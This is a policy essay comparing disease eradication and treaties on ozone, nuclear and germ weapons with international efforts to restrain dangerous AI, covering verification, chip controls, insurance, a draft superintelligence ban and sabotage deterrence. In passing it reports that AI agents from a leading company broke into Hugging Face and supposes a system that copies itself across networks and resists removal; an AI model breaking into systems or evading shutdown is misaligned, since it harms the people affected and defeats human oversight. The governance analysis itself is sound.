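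An eradication campaign also ends once it succeeds. A country pays for it once and then saves money every year, without having to keep choosing to take part. A developer that gives up a profitable system loses money every year, and the temptation to break its promise may grow as chips and methods improve. Every developer would have to keep its promise year after year, and small yearly chances of a breach add up, just as the yearly risks of accidents do.

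AI restraint therefore requires very strict control indefinitely, a position Barrett thinks no country should choose if it can avoid it. The closest equivalent to the dividend from eradication would be a reliable way to build powerful AI safely, because developers that adopted it could stop holding back.

No government wanted smallpox patients, and no company made money from them, so the eradication campaign had to overcome poverty, war and neglect, but hardly ever greed. The Soviet Union was a partial exception, since it secretly produced smallpox as a weapon even though it had proposed the campaign. The weapon became more useful as other countries stopped vaccinating. AI systems bring profit and may bring military power. When states want to keep what they are supposed to give up, the history of arms treaties is a closer guide than disease eradication.

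Finally, health workers could recover from failures. Bangladesh lost its smallpox-free status in 1972 and regained it three years later. The Kano boycott cost a great deal of money and left children paralysed in many countries, but vaccinators contained most of the outbreaks and later cleared Nigeria of wild polio. The weakest link delays eradication for everyone, but the campaign can try again the next year. Some AI failures would also be recoverable, as the Hugging Face break-in was. But if one failure could be both global and irreversible, countries would have to get every developer's cooperation before the first such failure, without the decades of practice that the smallpox and polio campaigns had.

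## How have treaties on nuclear weapons, germ weapons and ozone coped with states that break ranks?

Unlike smallpox, ozone-destroying chemicals made money for companies, and many governments have wanted nuclear or germ weapons. The treaties are meant to get states to give up these chemicals and weapons, but each has had members that cheated.

### A trade ban that made joining worthwhile

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the late 1970s the United States, Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in aerosol sprays without waiting for anyone else. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods reprints a 1988 estimate of what the United States would gain by carrying out the cuts in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987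 ozone treaty, alone or with the other members:

| | No controls | United States alone | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Net gain to the United States | – | $1.4 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

If the United States had acted alone to protect the ozone layer, its benefits would have been 65 times its costs, because it would have delayed much of the damage. But by 2100 the layer would have been almost as thin as if no country had acted.

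Most countries had less reason to act alone. They also faced a prisoner's dilemma, because even a country that wanted the ozone layer protected might do best if all the others gave up CFCs while it went on using some.

The Protocol at first required members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1999, and governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out. It also barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

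An invented example shows how the trade ban changes the game. Suppose that a country is deciding whether to join, and that m of the 100 other countries are members. Giving up CFCs costs it 8 more than it gains from its own cut. It also loses 0.2 for each country it can no longer trade with, which means the members if it stays out and the non-members if it joins. Joining is the cheaper choice if

8 + 0.2 × (100 − m) < 0.2 × m

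which is true when m is above 70.

| Members among the other 100 | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 50 | 18 | 10 |
| 70 | 14 | 14 |
| 90 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 8 | 20 |

Without the ban, a country would be worse off by 8 if it joined than if it stayed out, however many others had joined. With the ban, joining becomes an assurance game, and the difficulty is getting enough countries to join to pass the tipping point. A minimum number of ratifications helps. If the treaty takes effect only when 75 countries have ratified it, nobody gives up CFCs or loses any trade until the membership is large enough to make joining worthwhile. Barrett generalised the point in a 2016 paper. According to the summary in Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), states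 struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains why the ozone treaty's ban was believable. If members cut their output and kept trading freely, CFC production would move to non-members, and the members would lose the industry without saving the ozone, so they were better off imposing the ban. This shift in production, called leakage, makes restraint by a single country less effective, but it gives a large group a reason to punish outsiders.

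A trade ban can't always make countries join a treaty. If giving up CFCs cost 25 instead of 8 in the example, a country would stay out even if all 100 others had joined. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that tying a public good to trade produces a coordination game at best. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has also imposed trade restrictions, but Barrett's 2006 chapter reports that they had little effect. The commission had only about 35 members, so a country with a large home market, or with customers outside the group, could ignore them.

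Under the ozone treaty, rich members also began paying poor ones in 1990 for the extra cost of complying, and they had contributed $1.6 billion by the mid-2000s. Barrett thinks these payments made the trade threat fairer, since some countries had little interest in the ozone layer. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other advantages: people could easily understand the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and companies had reasonable substitutes for CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Protocol.

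Barrett also argues that a treaty that can deter states from staying out can deter members from cheating. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and he says this worked. But a threat aimed at governments has less effect on a factory owner who sells illegally at home.

### The factories in eastern China

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. All production for such uses should have ended by 2010, but in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the gas was disappearing from the air too slowly, which meant that somebody was making more of it. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China, and the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says they found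 widespread illegal use in the foam industry.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then traced much of the gas to eastern China. As Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains, monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded the pollution. The scientists used weather data to simulate where it had come from, and the simulations pointed mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

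Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the chemical in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Annual emissions worldwide rose by 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes, so the region accounted for 41 to 64 percent of the rise. The source of the rest is uncertain because the monitoring stations cover only parts of the world.

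The Chinese government cracked down after the findings came out, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, which NOAA (2021) describes as a return to the level before 2012. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, think that the world has avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Because of the illegal production, foam and other products in the region may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. This amount, about two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate, will leak out slowly.

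Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that this was "a major test of the Montreal Protocol, and it appears to have passed." That seems fair. The treaty can survive years of cheating in one region if somebody then stops it, as one would expect with a summation good.

But this was an easy test. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect it from another country, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect a few foam makers. Compliance is still in question for other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11. Some uses of it remain legal, so the emissions don't prove that anyone cheated.

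### Nuclear weapons

Unlike foam, a nuclear weapon can frighten other states out of attacking its owner. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, deserves part of the credit, but American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build their own.

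Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, members could get help with civilian nuclear power.

IAEA inspectors compare a state's records with the uranium and plutonium it actually has. They look for a shortfall of roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can't find an undeclared plant this way. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional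 agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set rules for selling nuclear equipment. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the group exempted India from its main restriction, so India got much of what NPT members get without joining the treaty.

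An outsider can also supply other states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December.

**North Korea** is the only state to have joined the NPT, left it and tested a weapon. It joined in 1985 but didn't let inspectors check its declaration of nuclear material until 1992. Their samples showed that it had probably extracted plutonium several times, although it admitted to doing so only once. When the IAEA asked to examine two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed to freeze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused it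 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested its first bomb in 2006 and has tested five more since.

Inspectors noticed the problem 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but the other members couldn't agree on a response that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb. The UN Security Council has imposed many sanctions since 2006, but China continued to trade with the country. In 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

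**South Africa** secretly built six nuclear weapons, then gave them up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction around the end of 1989, and the country joined the NPT in 1991 but disclosed the bombs only in 1993. Inspectors then compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. Historians give several reasons for the decision: Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the government wanted to end its isolation, and it may not have wanted to leave the bombs to a future Black-led government. Sanctions had made isolation painful, but the state also no longer wanted the weapons very much.

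One of several disputes now straining the NPT regime concerns Iran, a treaty member that accepted tight limits on enrichment in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of it, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors lost track of the uranium. Other governments may notice that Iran was attacked while still in the treaty, whereas North Korea has not been attacked since it left and built nuclear weapons.

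The nuclear powers' promise to disarm has looked weaker since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Non-proliferation is a weaker-link good rather than a strict weakest-link one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept most of its value after some states broke or avoided it, but each new nuclear state still adds to the chance of a nuclear war and gives its neighbours a reason to follow, as Pakistan followed India.

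### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has more than 180 members but no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. The programme's scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

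In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet germ weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later found that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

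For almost two decades, other members of the Biological Weapons Convention suspected the Soviet Union of violating the treaty but couldn't prove it, and the Soviet Union never faced a penalty under it. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the visitors. The United States still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

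Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's own defensive research. The first objection has some force, because the same fermenters can grow vaccines or weapons, and a state can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a vial. But the Soviet programme was so large that even imperfect inspections might have made it harder to hide.

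The harm one violator can do depends on the germ. People don't normally catch anthrax from each other, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed local, whereas an engineered smallpox virus could reach every country. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good for this reason. He expects each country to spend too little on prevention, because it gets only part of the benefit and can't rely on the others. He expects it to spend more on limiting damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

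Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and demand a substantial change in behaviour, all at the same time. By the same criteria, the Biological Weapons Convention attracts members and demands a great deal of them, but does almost nothing to make them comply.

### Where does AI fall?

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Germ weapons | AI |
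|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm one violator can do | Small and slow | Very large, but so far deterred | Local or worldwide, depending on the germ | Disputed |
| How visible the activity is | High, once the gas escapes | Fairly high, with some secret plants | Low | High for the largest training runs, low for use |
| Number of suppliers | Few | Few, plus smugglers | Many | Few for chips, many for published models |
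| What members can withhold | Trade in the chemicals and related products | Fuel, reactors, trade and protection | Little | Chips, cloud computing and customers |

Slow harms from AI, such as lost jobs, resemble ozone loss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, which suggests that at least some AI failures are comparable to the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. But a system that copied itself across the world's networks and resisted removal would be more like a contagious germ, and a single violator would be enough to cause that harm.

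A state may build a weapon that could endanger itself if it thinks it can protect itself. The Soviet Union worked on smallpox weapons even though the virus could have spread back to its own people. An AI developer that trusts its own safeguards could make the same mistake.

Frontier AI is easier to detect than germ weapons. If each chip draws one or two kilowatts, including cooling, the 190,000 Chinese chips needed to match Grok 4's training run in a month would use 190 to 380 megawatts, roughly as much as a few hundred thousand homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size. The 2,200 chips needed to match Kimi K2.5 would use only 2 to 4 megawatts, as an ordinary factory might. Outsiders who find a data centre also can't tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, a problem inspectors also have with fermenters.

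Treaties can sometimes avoid this problem by regulating equipment instead of behaviour. Oil tankers used to flush their tanks at sea, and for decades governments tried to limit how much oil they released, but nobody could check. Barrett's 2006 chapter describes how a 1970s agreement required separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and turn it away if it didn't, and compliance became perfect. Rules about chips would have a similar advantage, but a permitted chip can still run a forbidden model, whereas a ship with separate ballast tanks has little oil to flush.

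The speed of detection also matters. About six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first published evidence of it, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate. Published AI models have trailed the frontier by two to ten months, so a secret project could overtake the leaders well within six years. If the project's system then gave the violator a decisive military advantage, other states might find it as hard to punish as North Korea is now.

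The few companies that design and make the leading chips depend on the Dutch company ASML, the main source of the machines that print the finest circuits. The chip trade is therefore at least as concentrated as the nuclear trade was when exporters formed their group. But Huawei gives China an alternative, and customers already own millions of chips. Published weights have no equivalent in the nuclear case, because anyone can copy a model's files almost for free, whereas Khan had to ship centrifuges, which a navy could stop.

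**What members can withhold.** A group that included the chip-making states could deny outsiders chips, cloud computing and access to rich customers. Leakage might make the threat believable, as it did for ozone. If members limited their own AI systems while outsiders sold more powerful ones to the members' citizens, the members would have good reason to close their markets.

The threat would be strong against a small country but much weaker against the United States or China, which both have huge home markets and develop their own models. China, like the tuna-fishing nation, might have enough customers at home. It would be hard to punish the United States by withholding chips, because its companies design most of them.

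The result also depends on how much a state expects to lose by holding back. In the trade example, no number of members could persuade a country to join if it would lose more than 20 by holding back. A government that expects advanced AI to win its wars may put its loss far above that. Convincing evidence that the system would escape its control would reduce the loss it expects, as it would for a company.

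## What can be done about a developer or state that refuses to comply?

Governments and companies that want to contain AI can help a holdout become safer, make compliance more rewarding than defiance, withhold the equipment it needs, or attack its data centres. They can also try to reduce the number of parties able to build or run dangerous systems. A state that expects AI to win its wars may ignore measures that would stop a start-up, so the choice of remedy depends on who the holdout is.

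### Helping a careless developer

Giving safety tools to a developer that lacks them directly raises the lowest contribution, but some of those tools also help it build more powerful systems. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety work by how much capability it spreads. On their account, donors can share tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and basic features such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls. Alignment research and methods for making models more reliable are riskier to share, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful.

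Consider a careless developer whose systems each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A donated tool cuts this to 6 percent, but it also makes the systems so much more useful that the developer deploys two instead of one. The total risk rises from 10 to 11.6 percent. A donor therefore has to predict what the recipient will do with the tool, as well as check that it works.

Some developers don't want help with safeguards. A cloud company can provide them anyway by screening the requests sent to every model on its machines, like the masons who build an indifferent owner's dike on Anarchia. A careless client then gets safeguards it wouldn't have paid for. This doesn't work with a developer that owns its chips, because nobody can install the safeguards without its permission.

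### Making carelessness expensive

A firm may neglect safety because it could never pay for the damage it might do. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. It could halve that chance for $1 billion a year. On average, the precaution would save other people $5 billion a year but save the firm only $50 million, because the firm can't lose more than it owns.

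Compulsory insurance can close this gap if the premium matches the risk:

| What covers the damage | Firm's yearly saving from halving the risk | Is the $1 billion precaution worth it to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| Insurance up to $100 billion | $500 million | No |
| Insurance up to $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes. One specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, who would ideally own it jointly. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge the careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI businesses, so he has a stake in the idea.

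Insurance also gives firms a reason to take less care, because someone else pays for the damage, so the scheme helps only if the insurer's inspections more than offset this effect. No insurer has $1 trillion to pay out, and none has a record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. The table shows that a cheaper policy might not change the firm's behaviour. Insurance could not compensate anyone after human extinction, and a foreign developer need not buy a policy.

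Rules that bind only some of the firms building a product can make it less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

In a simple version of their model, each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the amount it adds itself. (This holds the firms' shares of the revenue fixed, although the full model lets them bargain.)

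| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must deliver at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must add 1, and specialist must deliver 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a minimum safety standard binds only the specialist, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. The final product is then less safe than it would have been without any rule. When suitable rules bind both firms, both earn more than they would without rules. Each firm's safety spending benefits the other, so each spends too little until it can count on the other to do its share.

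The model describes firms under one regulator, so it doesn't show that a treaty with missing members would backfire in the same way. But it is relevant to open-weight AI models. If a law made only the businesses that adapt those models responsible for safety, the developers that publish them would have less reason to build in safeguards, and anonymous users would ignore the law.

### Withholding chips and markets

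Other states can offer chips and customers to a holdout if it complies, which weakens its incentive to refuse. They can also deny it chips regardless of what it promises, to keep it from becoming a capable developer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Members could use AI infrastructure under supervision, while non-members would get neither advanced chips nor the machines for making them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how governments could keep track of chips. Manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer, and cloud companies would check who their customers are and what they plan to do, much as banks must.

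States that are willing to join may still fear being the only ones to hold back. A treaty can remove this fear by taking effect only after a minimum number of states ratify it, as the ozone treaty did, but the number is hard to choose when a single outsider could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten states have capable developers and each is independently 90 percent likely to ratify. A treaty that requires all ten has a 35 percent chance of taking effect, while one that requires any eight has a 93 percent chance. But any states that stay out may be the most careless. It might be better to name the states that must ratify, though this would give each of them a veto.

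Denying chips works poorly against China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have reason to build a chip supply chain that depends on nobody else. An embargo strengthens that reason, so it may slow China's developers now but make the threat of an embargo weaker later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States might not need international cooperation if strict export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. But a lead protects people only if the leader is careful, and in July 2026 a leading American company's models broke into Hugging Face.

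### Can inspectors tell who is complying?

Rewards and penalties both depend on knowing who has complied. Nobody knows how to check reliably whether an AI system is safe, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. In it, Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. They draw on earlier work, including a July 2025 report on verification from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

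*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model, because the agency combines site visits, cameras, satellite images, environmental samples and accounts of nuclear material. The comparison gives some hope that violations can be detected, but detection did not stop North Korea, which built its bomb after inspectors had caught it cheating. Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium, because an inspector can weigh uranium but can't tell what a chip has computed by looking at it.

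Engineers are trying to build meters into chips and to find ways for a developer to prove, without revealing its secrets, that a training run followed the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that such tools "do not yet exist at governance grade".

Even good verification tools will sometimes flag sites that follow the rules. Suppose one of 100 large data centres is breaking the rules, and a test catches 90 percent of violators but also flags 5 percent of honest sites. It will flag about five honest sites and usually the guilty one, so more than four alarms in five will be false. If inspectors act only when a second, equally accurate and independent test flags the same site, about three alarms in four will be genuine, but inspectors will miss the violator about one time in five. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, and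 extra layers could reduce both false alarms and missed violations if they are independent enough.

The tools could also be used for other purposes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying computation could give authorities far-reaching control over AI chips. It suggests designs in which a chip's owner volunteers the evidence and a regulator can't monitor or control the chip remotely. But a holdout wouldn't volunteer evidence, so these designs would reveal little about it.

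### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates the leading Chinese open-weight models used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

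The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. This may be its most intrusive rule, but the limits on chips would soon fail without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to match a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today:

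| Years of further research | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, a small unmonitored cluster could do in nine days what would have taken two years at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored computing until they were monitoring ordinary computers, which the draft describes as both wrong and impractical. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview and keep track of, but it concedes that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

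The treaty would be hardest to enforce against its two leading members. The United States and China would initially make up its Executive Council, which must unanimously approve surprise inspections of suspected sites, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both run their own intelligence operations and forbidding members to hide their activities from satellites. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

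If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could take "protective actions" against any state or group that was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and air strikes on data centres. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a non-member under attack would not have made that promise.

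Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China, but without worldwide enforcement, might gain a couple of years. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for a treaty with such enforcement, and propose reaching one in stages, starting with measures that build trust. The treaty has no means of forcing Washington or Beijing to join, so evidence of danger would have to persuade both.

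### Threatening sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers can restrain each other without a treaty. In their view, a state racing for dominance in AI threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of its system or loses it, so the rivals will sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none will try to gain dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

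A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, openly attack power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could protect their projects. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

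Deterrence of this kind would make preventing a dangerous project a best-shot good rather than a weakest-link one, because any one rival that was worried enough and able to attack could stop a careless state's project. It would also be subject to the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed rival would decide for everyone. If each of five rivals independently had a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one would make that mistake.

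Other researchers have questioned whether such a standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but says that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

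Secrecy is another difficulty. A state that doesn't know why its training run failed will probably blame its engineers and try again, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring further attempts. An attacker that reveals its responsibility invites retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to state in advance how they would respond to each provocation, and to build data centres away from cities.

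They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium as "toothless" without verification, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. But a state that relies on sabotage also has to find its rivals' secret projects and judge how dangerous they are. Under their plan, the state would get this information by spying, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections.

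Iran's nuclear programme is an imperfect test of whether sabotage or force can stop a state that refuses to comply. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, which seems to have delayed the programme without ending the country's interest in the technology. Bombing in 2025 did further damage but also made it harder for inspectors to see what Iran was doing.

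### Fewer developers and more concentrated power

Having fewer capable developers lowers the total risk even if none becomes more careful. Governments could reduce the number by licensing only a few companies, stopping developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models, or merging the leading projects into one international laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown little interest in a shared laboratory. They expect one nation's attempt at a monopoly to provoke its rivals, since satellites could easily find its facility.

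Whoever controlled the remaining projects would have enormous power, and any authority able to stop everyone else would need to monitor much of the world's computing. The policy researcher Adam Thierer raises this objection to worldwide regulation in general. His 2023 study for the R Street Institute, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls global control "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that many states will never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries improve theirs, and that mass surveillance and limits on research could create dangers worse than those they were meant to prevent.

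Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to produce tyranny. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. That is a serious danger, but their treaty would carry risks too, because it would put two governments in charge of the world's AI computing, and one of them is already authoritarian. How well other countries could resist abuse would depend on who else joined the Executive Council and how narrow its powers were.

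Thierer would rely on continuous dialogue, professional bodies and "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms. These can be enough for developers in an assurance game, but offer little protection against a developer that would go ahead whatever the others did. Thierer also wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities, and if every power follows that advice, each will have a reason to keep racing.

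### Where diplomacy stands

American policy in 2026 has combined talks with a refusal to pause. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted him and argued that it would be foolish not to test whether China was willing to pause. Bessent was due to lead the American side in AI talks after President Trump's May summit with President Xi Jinping, although one report said the talks wouldn't happen.

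After the two presidents met again in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments planned another exchange by November. These arrangements let them talk but don't limit what either may build. The incident channel could still be valuable, because a government that can explain an accident quickly is less likely to provoke an attack.

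On September 29, Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could reveal problems at companies willing to let auditors look. But it has no Chinese signatories, and a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation.

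Chinese views are harder to establish. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the American government to help slow the industry. According to the article, Beijing would probably not follow, since Chinese models now perform almost as well as American ones.

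If Chinese officials think about the United States as Bessent thinks about China, the two governments are in an assurance game, and reliable verification could change both decisions. But a government that wanted to win the race whatever its rival did could also use that rival as an excuse. Either government could test the other's motives, without giving up much, by offering to pause under inspection.

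### A firm, a great power and an anonymous user

| Remedy | Careless firm | Rival great power | Anonymous user of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tools and help | Useful if it wants them | Useful if it fears its own systems | None |
| Fines, licences and insurance | Strong where it operates | None | Very weak |
| Withholding chips and markets | Strong | Weak and probably temporary | Weak |
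| Threat of sabotage | Rarely needed | Some effect, with a risk of war | None |
| Control over publication | Strong, through national law | Only by agreement | Strong, but only before publication |

**A careless firm** is the easiest holdout to deal with, because its own government can inspect it, fine it or close it. The best remedy is a national law that binds every developer in the country, and insurance could add pressure. The law fails if the firm moves abroad or if the government values the firm's success more than its safety. Other states then have to deal with the government that hosts the firm.

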